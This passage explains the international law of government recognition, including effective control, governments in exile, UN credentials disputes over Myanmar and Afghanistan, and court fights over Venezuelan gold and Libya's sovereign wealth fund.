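This asymmetry follows from treating the government as the state's agent. Suppose strikers lock a company's managing director out of the factory, and nobody inside obeys the director's orders. The director still has the job, because the company appointed the director and the lockout does not show that it has appointed someone else. But a stranger who walks in and starts signing contracts has to prove that the company appointed them. A government that loses its capital also loses the means of carrying out its decisions, but that loss does not by itself identify a new agent for the state.

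A state has no equivalent of a shareholders' meeting, so other states have to infer which government it has appointed. Pavlopoulos treats the constitution as the most direct evidence. If a new regime has broken the constitution, effective control can serve as evidence instead. When people across the country obey the regime and seem likely to continue, outsiders conclude that the state has changed both its constitution and its government. Only the challenger therefore needs control to prove its appointment, because the incumbent has already proved its own.

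The difficulty with this account is its claim that the state has chosen. People may obey a junta because it will shoot them if they don't. Pavlopoulos answers that the state makes the choice as a legal person, and that the choice need not reflect what its population wants. This keeps the theory consistent, but "choice" then means little more than the outcome of a struggle that other states are prepared to accept.

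### What decides who the government is

Under the traditional test, effective control alone makes a regime the government of a state. The classic authority is the *Tinoco* arbitration of 1923. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and ruled for thirty months. Britain never recognised his government, but later brought claims based on concessions his government had granted. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, reasoned that non-recognition is usually good evidence that a regime lacks "independence and control", but loses some of its weight if states withheld recognition because they disliked how the regime took power. He concluded that Tinoco's regime had been the government of Costa Rica because it had controlled the country.

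Crawford thinks the standard is still secure control of all or most of the territory. Anderson (2025), in *Recognition, between Domestic and International Law*, also reports that states have largely accepted that a regime in effective control is entitled to be treated as the government, although each state remains free to decide whether to recognise it formally. American presidents have used that freedom widely, recognising opposition movements with limited control in Libya and Venezuela and refusing to recognise the Taliban, who appeared to control Afghanistan. Critics consider some of these decisions unlawful interference.

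How much control a claimant needs depends partly on whether it has rivals. For a claimant with a rival, Pavlopoulos applies a test close to the one Morrison described in 1951: authority over a substantial majority of the territory and population, with a reasonable prospect of lasting. Holding the capital is unlikely to be enough in law, although in practice states tend to recognise whoever holds it. Less control may be enough for a broad coalition or a claimant without rivals. How much less is unclear, because only some states recognised Somalia's interim government of 1991, which was itself a coalition.

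Pavlopoulos gives the constitution much more weight than Taft did. According to Pavlopoulos, a challenger with secure control used to displace even a constitutional government, but that rule changed in the early 1990s.

| Claimant | To become the government | To remain the government after losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | It must claim office under the existing constitution and be free of foreign control. It needs no effective control of the country. | It must maintain its claim and stay free of foreign control. |
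| Unconstitutional | It must have effective control, be free of foreign control and face no constitutional rival. | It keeps its status until a constitutional rival appears or another rival, itself free of foreign control, wins effective control. |

Several cases fit these rules well. Other states accepted Alassane Ouattara as president of Côte d'Ivoire after the 2010 election and Adama Barrow as president of the Gambia after the 2016 election, while the men they had beaten still held power. After soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of Honduras in 2009, other governments kept treating him as president. They had done the same for Haiti's president after he was deposed in 1991.

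Egypt fits the rule less easily. Pavlopoulos lists the regime that took power there in 2013 among the unconstitutional governments that other states generally accepted. But Mohamed Morsi, the elected president whom the army had removed, still insisted at his trial that November that he was the president. On a strict reading of the rule, his claim should have prevailed. The case suggests that a constitutional title now often prevails over control, but not always.

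Another school holds that democratic election decides, or at least should decide, which government keeps its status. The four presidents just named had all won elections, so their cases support this view equally well, but other cases count against it. When Myanmar's army refused to hand over power after losing the 1990 election, the elected members formed a government in exile, but almost no one supported its claim. In 2014 Britain and Lithuania accepted a transitional government appointed by Ukraine's parliament, although the president it replaced had won an election and still claimed office. The lawyer Jean d'Aspremont, a supporter of the democratic view, wrote in 2006 that democratic origins could usually overcome a government's ineffectiveness, but in 2011 he wrote that the emphasis on such origins was "ebbing away". Elections seem to matter mainly where a constitution makes them the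 route to office.

### Autonomy, and whose interference it excludes

Pavlopoulos also requires every government to be autonomous, so a claimant fails if it is "subordinate to a foreign entity". This requirement protects the state's freedom of action, because a state acts abroad through its government, and a foreign power that commanded the government could commit the state to anything it wanted. Many lawyers call this requirement "independence". Pavlopoulos prefers "autonomy" because states can also be independent, and an independent state can have a government that takes orders from a foreign power.

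A government fails the test only if foreign control systematically and permanently overbears its decision-making on a wide range of matters. Influence over decisions is not enough, and influence over who sits in the cabinet may not be either. The law also presumes that a government is autonomous, and anyone who denies it faces what Crawford has called "a formidable burden of proof". The presumption is reversed only for an unconstitutional regime that comes to power during a foreign occupation or through an unlawful use of force.

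Two cases from 1979 show how states have applied the reversed presumption. Most states accepted the government that followed Tanzania's overthrow of Amin in Uganda, but not the one that Vietnam installed in Cambodia after driving out Pol Pot, apparently because only the Cambodian government needed foreign troops to survive. This reasoning treats needing another country's soldiers as the same thing as taking its orders, but a government can do the first without the second. Somalia's transitional governments certainly needed foreign troops, but this does not show that Ethiopia or the African Union made their decisions.

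A constitutional government can fail the test too. Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy took over from the last government of the French Republic by a vote of parliament in July 1940, and many states accepted it. In November 1942 it ordered French forces to resist the Allied landings in North Africa. Canada concluded that the men in "nominal control" of the French government had no effective independence left, and withdrew recognition. Vichy's administration still obeyed its ministries, so Canada's objection was that Germany was making the decisions.

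Pavlopoulos means interference by another state. "Foreign entity" could cover more than states, but the explanation of the rule and all the examples of puppet governments concern one state's domination of another. Control by someone inside the country falls outside the definition. If a president signs whatever the army's commander wants, the president may be a figurehead, but the government is still autonomous in this sense.

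The law can also treat someone without formal office as a ruler because he holds power. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his formal post in Libya in 1979 and said in 2011 that he had no office to resign from. Pavlopoulos nonetheless treats him as having kept a claim to govern because he commanded the armed forces, and a French court regarded him as head of state because of the functions he "effectively and continuously" performed.

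### Kuwait's government in exile

Governments in exile are the hardest test of the asymmetry, because they have usually lost all control at home. Talmon (1999), in *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, looked at some seventy-five groups that had claimed to be governments in exile since the beginning of the twentieth century, 41 of which had been recognised by at least one state. Talmon derived four criteria from the reasons that states gave: there must be a state to represent, the exiles must be representative of it, they must be independent, and the government in place at home must result from a breach of international law.

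Kuwait met all four conditions in 1990. Iraq invaded on 2 August and proclaimed a Provisional Free Kuwaiti Government the same day. The emir and his ministers escaped to Saudi Arabia. Iraq annexed Kuwait on 8 August, and the UN Security Council declared the annexation null and void the next day. Because an unlawful annexation does not end a state, the exiled ministers still had a state to represent.

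It was harder to show that the exiled Kuwaiti government represented its people, because the emir had dissolved parliament in 1986, suspended parts of the constitution and ruled by decree. Talmon argues that a government driven out by an unlawful invasion is strongly presumed to represent its people, even if unelected, until they can again choose freely. The Kuwaiti government still tried to strengthen its position. In October 1990 it brought more than 1,000 Kuwaitis to a congress in Jeddah, where leading opposition members declared their loyalty to it, reportedly in return for a promise to restore the constitution.

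A group that forms a government abroad gets no such presumption, so the law favours exiled governments that once held power at home. In June 1945 the United States refused to recognise the Korean Provisional Government, based in China, because it had never administered any part of Korea and nobody could show that it represented Koreans.

The independence requirement is easy to meet in practice, since every exiled government depends on its hosts. The Czechoslovak government in wartime London relied on British credits and needed the Treasury's approval for each mission it sent abroad, but it still met the requirement. So did Kuwait's government, which relied on Saudi Arabia for refuge and on a foreign coalition to recover the country.

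Iraq had breached international law, and as early as 6 August the Security Council called on states not to recognise any regime Iraq set up. Talmon argues that only such a breach entitles other states to disregard a government that is actually in control. Otherwise, recognising its exiled rival would be unlawful interference. The coalition drove Iraq out in February 1991, and the emir's government, which had kept its status throughout, went home.

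When a government stays behind under occupation, other states cannot recognise an exiled government in its place until they stop recognising the first. This kept states that recognised Vichy from recognising Charles de Gaulle's movement as the government of France. They withdrew recognition at very different times: Britain in June 1940, before the government had moved to Vichy, the United States in November 1942, and Switzerland and Sweden only in August 1944. Such different decisions about the same government suggest that the test of independence leaves much room for political judgment.

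Pavlopoulos rejects two of Talmon's criteria, that the situation at home be illegal and that the government be representative. Belgium and Serbia had recognised governments in exile during the First World War, when international law did not yet prohibit going to war, so illegality cannot be essential. Serbia is the better example, because Germany broke a treaty by invading neutral Belgium. Pavlopoulos also thinks that "representative" is often just another word for "constitutional". On this account, Kuwait's exiled government kept its status because it was the incumbent and its only rival was an Iraqi puppet.

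Both theories give the right result for Kuwait, but they differ on coups. If soldiers overthrow an elected president without foreign help, Talmon's criteria forbid other states to keep recognising the president, unless the country has bound itself by treaty to remain democratic. Talmon therefore had to call the continued recognition of several ousted governments in the 1990s, including Sierra Leone's, unlawful in principle. Later practice, as in Honduras, has fit Pavlopoulos's theory better.

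### Britain stops recognising governments

States used to announce that they recognised a new government, which marked the transfer of status from the old one. Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, criticised this custom in 1930 as a way of interfering in other countries' affairs, and many states later abandoned it. Britain did so in April 1980, explaining that many of its partners and allies already did not formally recognise governments, and that people had mistaken British announcements for signs of approval.

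The old practice had recently proved awkward over Cambodia. Britain withdrew recognition from Pol Pot's government in December 1979, almost a year after that government had lost the capital, but did not recognise the regime that Vietnam had installed. Recognising either one would have looked like endorsing mass murder in the first case or an invasion in the second.

Since 1980 Britain has normally left others to infer from its dealings with a regime whether it regards that regime as a government. Ministers apply Carrington's test of effective control to regimes that take power unconstitutionally. Courts often have to decide for themselves whether a regime is the government, as Hobhouse did.

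Crawford considers the result unfortunate. Official letters to the courts can be indecisive, and a test based mainly on dealings and facts is a poor guide when the legal question is whether a foreign power imposed the regime. Britain has also made exceptions when much depended on the answer. In 2011 it certified that the National Transitional Council, not Gaddafi's government, was the government of Libya, which gave the council access to Libyan bank accounts in England. A few years later, two rival Libyan authorities each appointed a chairman of the country's investment fund. The Foreign Office said it recognised neither authority, and an English judge adjourned the resulting case.

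The policy left the asymmetry in place but made it harder to see when status passes from one government to another. Under the old practice, an incumbent losing a war could learn from a public announcement that Britain had withdrawn recognition. Now the change may be gradual, as ministers stop holding meetings and do not replace ambassadors.

### How long can a government be powerless?

Neither Talmon nor Pavlopoulos sets a limit in months or years. Talmon's presumption for a government expelled by an invader lasts until the people can freely decide on their future government, which might take decades. Under Pavlopoulos's rules, a constitutional government keeps its status as long as it maintains its claim. Hobhouse writes "for a time" without giving a figure.

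State practice sets no fixed limit on how long a government can keep recognition after losing control. Kuwait's government returned within seven months. The Polish government that fled in 1939 kept British and American recognition until July 1945, when both countries switched to a government in Warsaw, and the Vatican recognised it until 1958. Pol Pot's government lost most of Cambodia in January 1979, but it and the coalition that succeeded it kept recognition for more than eleven years.

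In a more recent case, President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi of Yemen resigned in January 2015 after the Houthi movement had taken the capital, then withdrew his resignation the following month. Almost every state continued to accept him as president until he handed his powers to a council in April 2022. He had won a two-year term in 2012, later extended by a year, so for most of that period his constitutional mandate had also expired. The United States was stricter with Panama, recognising the ousted president Eric Arturo Delvalle only until his term expired on 1 September 1989.

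A powerless government therefore usually keeps its status until it resigns, a rival consolidates control, or the population chooses someone else. If none of these happens, the law as Pavlopoulos and Talmon describe it has no mechanism for ending that status. An incumbent with no credible rival could in principle keep its status indefinitely without power, and other states have little reason to challenge it because they need somebody to deal with.

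### Rewarding fiction or rewarding force

In 1933 an American court objected to such fictions in a case about the Soviet government, which the United States had refused to recognise since the revolution. The judges wrote that to deny that it governed Russia was "to give to fictions an air of reality which they do not deserve". It is equally a fiction to treat an incumbent that governs nothing as the government. That incumbent can sign agreements for people who have no means of controlling it, while those who run the country cannot sign for them.

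Even Pol Pot's government in Cambodia, which had caused the deaths of more than a million people out of about 7.3 million, kept its recognition after the Vietnamese invasion, largely because other states would not endorse its conquerors. Talmon proposes changing the law so that a government guilty of such crimes would forfeit its status when it loses control.

The strongest argument for this rule is that the alternative would reward force. If status followed control at once, an invader could take a capital, install a cabinet and immediately have it sign a treaty ceding the country's oil fields. Iraq tried something close to this in Kuwait. Refusing to recognise such a cabinet denies the invader a signature that other states and foreign banks will honour, although it does not drive out the army.

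This reply works much better against invaders than against domestic rebels. Under the traditional rule, rebels who won a civil war eventually became the government, and the asymmetry only made them wait until their victory was secure. Giving constitutional governments priority over successful coups removes some of the reward for seizing power. It also prolongs the fiction that the ousted government still governs, as in Yemen, where the rebels who held the capital were largely Yemenis.

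Courts and governments have found ways to make the fiction less harmful. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was then occupying illegally, the International Court of Justice held that South Africa's official acts there were invalid, but that its registrations of births, deaths and marriages were not. English and American courts have made similar exceptions for private matters under unrecognised regimes.

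Even states that recognise a powerless government may hesitate to rely on its consent to justify using force. When the United States invaded Panama in December 1989, it recognised Guillermo Endara as president and had his support, but it based its legal case on self-defence. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, later explained that Endara's consent would have been enough by itself only if his government had controlled Panamanian territory and been able to exercise governmental powers.

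## How states and the United Nations decide who speaks for a country

Each foreign ministry decides for itself which government to recognise. Separately, the United Nations checks every year who may represent each member at the General Assembly. No court applies the rules on governments to every country. *The Role of the General Assembly in Determining the Legitimacy of Governments* (Barber, 2022) points out that international law also has no established process for states to decide together who governs one of them.

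### When a foreign ministry has to choose

A foreign ministry usually does not have to choose. After an election or an ordinary resignation, other states deal with the new government without raising the question of recognition. Many states have also stopped formally announcing that they recognize new governments, as Britain did in 1980. A committee of the International Law Association found in 2016 that most of the states it studied followed Estrada's reasoning. Barber argues that such policies only spare governments from making public statements. Governments still have to decide whom to trade with and whose signature to accept on a treaty. The legal scholar Brad Roth, whom Barber quotes, thinks the policies usually amount to automatically accepting whoever has effective control.

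After a coup or a rebel victory, states find it harder to stay silent about whether they recognise the new government. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that the United States could recognise an Afghan government only if it upheld basic rights and did not harbour terrorists. Canada refused recognition because the Taliban had replaced an elected government by force and were a terrorist organisation. Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked other states not to recognise the Taliban unilaterally. None of these positions depended on how much of Afghanistan the Taliban controlled.

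### The capital-city test

Public statements like these come from a few prominent cases and are a poor guide to what states usually do. In *High Stakes and Low Bars*, Landau-Wells (2018) studied how states responded to all 61 civil wars that began between 1945 and 2014 and were fought over the government of the whole country. She used official documents, histories and press reports on each war to find when another state recognised one side or deliberately declined to.

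Landau-Wells counted a statement as recognition only if it accepted a group as the government, not just as the representatives of its people. She gave equal weight to opening formal diplomatic or consular relations and to signing a bilateral treaty, so her method also covers states that no longer announce recognition. She treated a war as continuing as long as at least 100 people a year died in battle.

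She compared two explanations. The first is self-interest. A foreign government can use recognition to help a friendly side win or to secure an oil contract, but it risks embarrassment if the side it recognises loses, and withholding recognition may alienate the eventual winner. If states act from self-interest, they should recognise rebels early when they have something to gain and little risk of backing the wrong side. The second explanation is a rule that whoever controls the capital is the government. If states follow that rule, they should wait until the capital changes hands, even when earlier recognition would benefit them.

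In these wars, authority passed unconstitutionally to a new government 18 times. In 16 cases, another state recognised the rebels before they had won. The rebels were seldom close to winning. After recognition, the fighting lasted a median of 6.8 more years and a mean of 9.7, and it ended within a year only in China and Ethiopia. In 13 cases, the rebels also took the country's seat at the United Nations before winning the war. If states had waited for undisputed control, as many lawyers say they must, they would have recognised almost none of these governments when they did.

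Landau-Wells finds that states have generally recognised whoever held the capital. The rare exceptions are mostly American refusals to recognise communist governments during the Cold War. Libya in 2011 fits both explanations, because a few allies recognised the rebels months before the assault on Tripoli, while most states waited for it.

The same figures show that incumbents are secure. The 18 irregular transfers took place in at most 18 of the 61 wars, so at least 43 wars, or 70 per cent, brought no irregular change of government.

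An earlier study, *Capital Cities in Civil Wars* (Landau-Wells, 2008), follows a few wars in more detail. Charles Taylor invaded Liberia at the end of 1989, held about two-thirds of it by the middle of 1990 and later held up to 90 per cent. He had ministries, a currency and his own capital at Gbarnga, and he received representatives of foreign governments. But a West African force held the centre of Monrovia, the national capital, out to about nine kilometres from the port. The countries that sent the force supported an interim government led by Amos Sawyer, and other states did not acknowledge Taylor's claim to be president. He tried and failed to take Monrovia in 1992 and 1996, and became president only by winning an election in 1997.

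In 1980, while Hissène Habré was still fighting for Chad's capital, N'Djamena, his representative claimed the country's seat at a meeting of the Organisation of African Unity. The organisation rejected the claim. Habré captured the city in June 1982. By October he was attending a Franco-African summit as president, and the United Nations accepted his delegates.

### Why the capital, and how far the finding goes

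Effective control is hard to judge from abroad in the middle of a war. States also need an answer quickly, because international organisations deal with representatives of every member country every day. The number of doubtful cases has grown with the number of states and civil wars. Landau-Wells suggests that states replace the judgement about control with a single fact that anyone can observe, a habit she compares to the mental shortcuts psychologists call heuristics.

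Outsiders have some reason to suppose that whoever holds the capital controls the state's institutions, because the ministries, the treasury, the central bank and the main airport are usually there. Landau-Wells warns that this assumption is often untrue, and Monrovia in 1990 was a clear counterexample.

The habit also gives fighters a strong reason to take the capital but no reason to keep it intact. Rebels contested the capital in 19 cases. In 12 of them, the fighting destroyed more than half of the city's infrastructure, drove out most of its people, or did both. Landau-Wells proposes that states stop treating control of territory as sufficient for recognition, and that the United Nations make non-recognition a formal option. States could then demand, for example, a minimum standard of conduct in battle.

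The two explanations are harder to tell apart than they appear from the figures. Taking the capital is also a sign of who is likely to win, so a cautious government acting only in its own interest would often wait for the capital to fall before recognizing a new government. The long wars after recognition count against this reading, since the fall of the capital plainly did not settle them, but the side in the capital may still have been more likely to win.

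Eighteen transfers are also too few to generalise from with much confidence, and the data exclude wars of secession, coups and governments built by outsiders. The last exclusion matters most for nominal governments, because outsiders are especially likely to make the decisions in a government they built.

Afghanistan fits the test poorly because only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised the Taliban as its government, although they held Kabul from 1996 to 2001.

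### How the United Nations checks credentials

The United Nations has a written procedure, which it repeats for every session of the General Assembly:

1. A week before the session opens in September, each member state should send the Secretary-General the names of its delegates. The head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister must sign this document, known as the delegation's credentials.
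2. The Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine member states. China, Russia and the United States regularly sit on it, and the other six change from year to year.
3. The committee meets in the autumn, often only once, and goes through a memorandum from the Secretary-General that lists the papers each country has sent. If two authorities have sent rival names for one country, it can accept one set or postpone its decision.
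4. The Assembly approves or rejects the committee's report.
5. Until the Assembly decides, a delegate whose credentials another state has challenged sits provisionally, with the same rights as everyone else. When the committee postpones a choice between rivals, this leaves the existing delegation in place.

The United Nations checks delegates' credentials only lightly. Its *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) describes a single meeting, on 20 November of that year. By then, 84 countries had sent formal credentials with the required signature. Another 106 had sent only a copy, or a letter or note from their own mission in New York. The committee accepted both groups, on the understanding that the second would send formal documents as soon as possible. For more than half of the members, the evidence could therefore be a letter from the mission whose staff were seeking accreditation.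 Sierra Leone had sent nothing. The remaining two members, Myanmar and Afghanistan, had each sent two rival sets of names, and the committee postponed both decisions without a vote.

Accepting a delegation's credentials does not commit a member state to recognising the government that issued them. The United Nations press summary *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Welcoming International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* records that in December 2025 the Assembly approved that year's credentials without a vote, including those of Nicolás Maduro's delegates from Venezuela. Ecuador, Argentina, Peru and Paraguay then said that their agreement did not amount to tacit recognition of Maduro's government. Venezuela's delegate replied that it was dangerous to try to reject a country's credentials over political disagreements.

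### Control or legitimacy?

The procedure specifies who must sign but not how to choose between two people who both claim that right. In 1950, when two governments claimed to represent China, Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, suggested asking which of them could use the state's resources and direct its people. Applying this test of effective control comes close to asking who makes the decisions. Later that year, the Assembly adopted a vaguer formula, under which it would consider such disputes in light of the UN Charter's purposes and the circumstances of each case.

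UN officials have since described the credentials process as procedural and separate from the question of a government's legitimacy. Barber observes that states and other UN bodies still look to it for guidance on legitimacy because they have no other source.

Barber examines military interventions to find out which standard states apply in practice. A foreign army may enter a country at the invitation of its government but not of its rebels, so states show whom they regard as the government when they accept an invitation as valid. Haiti's elected president asked for help after the army deposed him in 1991, and the Security Council authorised a multinational force. Sierra Leone's president asked for help after a coup in 1997, and a West African force led by Nigeria restored him to power. France intervened in Mali after the coup of 2012, and Saudi Arabia intervened in Yemen in 2015. The leaders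 who asked for help lacked control of their territory, but they had won elections, and the Security Council had backed their claims or condemned their overthrow. Most states regarded the interventions as lawful.

Ukraine is Barber's contrasting case. In 2014 Russia justified its intervention there by citing a request from Viktor Yanukovych, the president who had just lost power, and other states rejected the argument. Barber concludes that effective control normally decides who may invite foreign troops, but that broad international agreement on a government's legitimacy, unlike one state's opinion, can outweigh it. This conclusion goes further than Sofaer's view of Panama, which still required control.

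Most of this evidence comes from the Security Council and African regional organisations, so it shows less about the Assembly. The Assembly did take a position on Haiti in 1991, when it demanded the return of the country's "legitimate government". Barber wants it to use such resolutions more often, so that states and courts have an explicit, reasoned opinion and don't have to infer one from a seating decision. The main difficulty is political, because a resolution requires a majority of states to take sides in public, and since 2021 they have mostly preferred to postpone the choice.

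### The seats of Myanmar and Afghanistan

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi in February 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul that August. Both new regimes controlled the capital and the foreign ministry, and both asked to replace their country's envoy to the United Nations. According to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*, the Credentials Committee deferred its decision on both seats that December, and the General Assembly accepted the deferral without a vote.

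The committee has done much the same every year since. In 2022 it also put off a decision on rival claims to Libya's seat. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022) quotes the committee's wording, which allowed it to return to the matter "at a future time" in the same session. In practice, a new committee has received new rival claims the next autumn.

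Myanmar's UN envoy, Kyaw Moe Tun, represents the National Unity Government, which a committee of ousted members of parliament announced in April 2021. He uses the seat actively. He made 76 statements during the session that began in 2024, according to a National Unity Government count that Mizzima's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative* (2025) reproduced.

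The regime tried again to remove him in 2026. On 13 September it announced that it had revoked his status, accusing him of illegal activities, which he denies. It wanted to replace him with Aung Thurein, a former colonel. The committee deferred the decision again on 2 December, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). Two of the committee's nine members, China and Russia, support the regime.

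The committee postponed the choice of who would represent Myanmar, and Kyaw Moe Tun stayed as envoy because he was already there. A postponement lets states that disagree about the regime avoid a vote that either side might lose. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement by 191 organisations that support him, overstates the outcome by calling it a "principled decision" and a clear message that the United Nations will not recognise the junta.

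Holding Myanmar's seat in the UN General Assembly has not determined who represents the country elsewhere. Barber notes that in the first half of 2021, the junta's representatives spoke for Myanmar at the UN Human Rights Council and at the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization left Myanmar's seat empty while they waited for guidance from the Assembly.

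In early 2022 the International Court of Justice let the junta defend Myanmar against a charge of genocide, although the civilian government had told the court that it was the country's proper representative. On 19 November 2026 the court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. The judgment binds the state, whose government in the capital and envoy to the United Nations are on opposite sides of a war.

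Afghanistan's envoy has even less government backing. The republic that the Taliban overthrew no longer has a working government anywhere, and its president fled the country. In 2024 the mission's chargé d'affaires wrote the letter naming Afghanistan's delegates, while the foreign ministry in Kabul sent a rival letter. *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that the country's representative, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, did not address the Assembly in September 2026.

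Afghanistan has also had trouble keeping its vote. Under the UN Charter, a state that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly unless the Assembly accepts that it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. A United Nations summary of a 2025 meeting records that the Assembly excused Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe, but not Afghanistan. The mission that holds Afghanistan's seat does not have the country's taxes, which the Taliban collect. In late November 2026 an Afghan television programme, Ariana News' *Tahawol* (2026), was still discussing the deadlock.

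The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted in 2022 that the committee had also deferred its decision when the Taliban first ruled, and that the ambassador of the government they had toppled remained the UN envoy until the Taliban fell in 2001.

Myanmar's military has held Naypyidaw for more than five years, and the Taliban have held Kabul for as long, but neither has gained its country's UN seat. Russia sits on the Credentials Committee and recognised the Taliban in July 2025, but this did not break the deadlock. Decisions are not always deferred. Most of the successful rebels in Landau-Wells's study took over their country's seat while the war was still going on. But when states cannot agree, a foreign ministry can still deal with whoever controls the capital, whereas the UN procedure favours whoever already has the seat.

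### A government that nobody challenges

Foreign ministries usually reconsider whom to recognise when a government has lost its capital or fallen in a coup. The UN Credentials Committee checks every delegation every year, but disputes normally start when a rival also submits a list of delegates. A government that took office lawfully, holds its capital and has no rival will therefore normally keep its recognition and have its delegation accepted, no matter who actually makes its decisions.

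The committee can establish that a foreign minister signed a list of delegates, but it has no routine way to find out whether the minister chose them or merely signed someone else's list. A foreign ministry has better sources, because its diplomats meet the people in government and may learn who gives the orders. But nothing obliges it to act on what they report, and the capital-city test gives it no reason to, because the test depends only on which claimant is in the capital. Many people saw Sawyer's interim government in Liberia as a Nigerian puppet, but the test would still count it as the government because it was in the capital.

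Neither procedure includes a step for gathering evidence of foreign control, so usually no one tests the legal presumption that a sitting government is autonomous.

States can challenge a delegation even when no rival claims its seat. In 1974 the General Assembly rejected the credentials of South Africa's apartheid government and shut its delegates out of the session. The United Nations came closest to judging who made a government's decisions in the case of Hungary. Soviet troops crushed the uprising there in 1956 and put János Kádár in power, and for several years afterwards the Assembly declined to rule on his delegates' credentials.

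In both cases the objectors acted on facts that were widely known, the apartheid laws in one and the entry of Soviet tanks into Budapest in the other. If someone took over a government's decisions without an invasion or a coup, another state would first have to find out, and then persuade a majority to reject credentials that were formally in order. Even that might change little, since Kádár's delegates kept their seats throughout, and the United Nations resumed accepting their credentials in the early 1960s while he was still in power.

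## What the title is worth and why other states keep it alive

A government that has lost control of its country can still act for it abroad. According to Landau-Wells, recognition lets one side in a civil war draw on the state's assets, receive military aid openly and borrow as a sovereign. A recognised government can also sue in foreign courts, claim immunity from them, sign treaties and vote in international organisations. These powers can be worth billions of dollars, but the government often has trouble turning them into cash.

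### Venezuela's gold and Libya's wealth fund

Venezuela keeps 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. In 2018 the Bank declined a request to withdraw part of it, citing anti-money-laundering rules, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Britain recognised Guaidó the following year, and the rival boards of Venezuela's central bank then sent the Bank conflicting instructions about nearly $1 billion of the gold. They also disputed roughly $120 million from a swap contract with Deutsche Bank, which court-appointed receivers were holding, as the UK Supreme Court (2021) recorded.

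In the dispute between Guaidó's and Maduro's rival boards of Venezuela's central bank, the High Court ruled for Guaidó's board and the Court of Appeal for Maduro's. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board*, the Supreme Court held in December 2021 that English judges could not examine whether Guaidó's appointments to the bank were lawful in Venezuela, because Britain had recognised him as interim president. Maduro's board could then argue only that Venezuela's own supreme court had struck the appointments down. The Commercial Court in London refused in 2022 to give effect to the Venezuelan rulings, and Maduro's later challenges failed.

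Guaidó never governed Venezuela, so his board owed its victory to British recognition, but the gold stayed in the vault. The opposition assembly that had backed Guaidó ended his interim presidency around the turn of 2023 but kept the board, mainly to stop Maduro from getting the money. For most of the dispute, recognition kept the gold from Maduro but didn't let anyone in Venezuela use it.

American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. The British foreign secretary told MPs that month that Britain's position had not changed. On 24 June two earthquakes killed more than 3,800 people, and Rodríguez wrote to King Charles asking for Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England to pay for reconstruction, as IntelliNews' *Venezuela asks UK to release Bank of England gold for earthquake relief* (2026) reported. In August her government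 and the opposition assembly agreed to recover the gold together. The United States supervised their talks, and the proceeds would pass through accounts at the US Treasury.

Even an agreement between the two sides did not release the gold. A British minister visited Caracas in December, and *Venezuela y Reino Unido respaldan al BCV por oro en Londres* (Bastidas, 2026), a Venezuelan state radio report, said Britain had agreed to back the central bank as the only authority over the gold. But *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England* (MercoPress, 2026) found no mention of the gold in the British statements about the visit. The embassy repeated that the Bank could not act until a UK court made a new order establishing who had authority. During the delay, the gold's value rose from $1.95 billion in 2020 to about $4 billion by the summer of 2026.

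The dispute over the Libyan Investment Authority, Libya's sovereign wealth fund, produced a clearer winner. The fund has tens of billions of dollars, more than $1 billion of it in England. Four men claimed to be its chairman, each tracing his appointment to a different Libyan authority (*Mahmoud v Breish and Hussein*, Court of Appeal, 2020). The fund was meanwhile suing two investment banks in London, and it was unclear who was entitled to instruct its lawyers. From 2015 the court had receivers pursue the claims on the fund's behalf. One claim failed at trial, and the other settled just before trial for close to $1 billion.

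An English judge adjourned the first case over the chairmanship in 2016. Two years later, the Foreign Office met one claimant's lawyers and then wrote that Britain supported the Government of National Accord, which the United Nations had helped to create, as "the legitimate executive authorities of Libya". It added that Britain continued to recognise that government's appointees.

Those letters decided the main issue, because under the "one voice" principle an English court must accept a clear statement from the British government about who governs another country. Two of the rival claimants wanted to argue that the Government of National Accord had never properly taken office, because Libya's parliament had not passed the vote of confidence required by the agreement that created it. Parliament had indeed never passed one, but the judge refused to hear the argument. He let them argue that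 the government's appointment of a chairman broke Libyan law in other ways, for instance because the fund's board had five members when the law required seven. He rejected those arguments in March 2020 and declared the government's appointee chairman.

During the case, forces from eastern Libya were besieging Tripoli and already held much of the rest of the country. The Court of Appeal did not need to consider how much territory the recognised government controlled. It read the Foreign Office's letters as confirming that this government controlled the oversight of the fund, which was the only control that mattered to the case.

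### Suing and being sued

In 1991 Liberia's interim government, under Amos Sawyer, sued Bickford, the American lawyer for a state-owned mining company, to recover property worth $1,681,000. Bickford agreed that the property belonged to Liberia but doubted that the question of who represented Liberia had been settled. Charles Taylor's rival administration, which controlled most of the country, asked to join the case and argued that Sawyer's government was not legitimate.

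The United States had not formally recognised either Sawyer's interim government or Taylor's. *Liberia v. Bickford* (Field, 1994) reports that in January 1992 the New York court received a statement from the State Department that letting the interim government sue would be consistent with American foreign policy interests. The statement did not mention Taylor's claim. The court deferred to the State Department, accepted Sawyer's government as Liberia's representative and excluded Taylor's.

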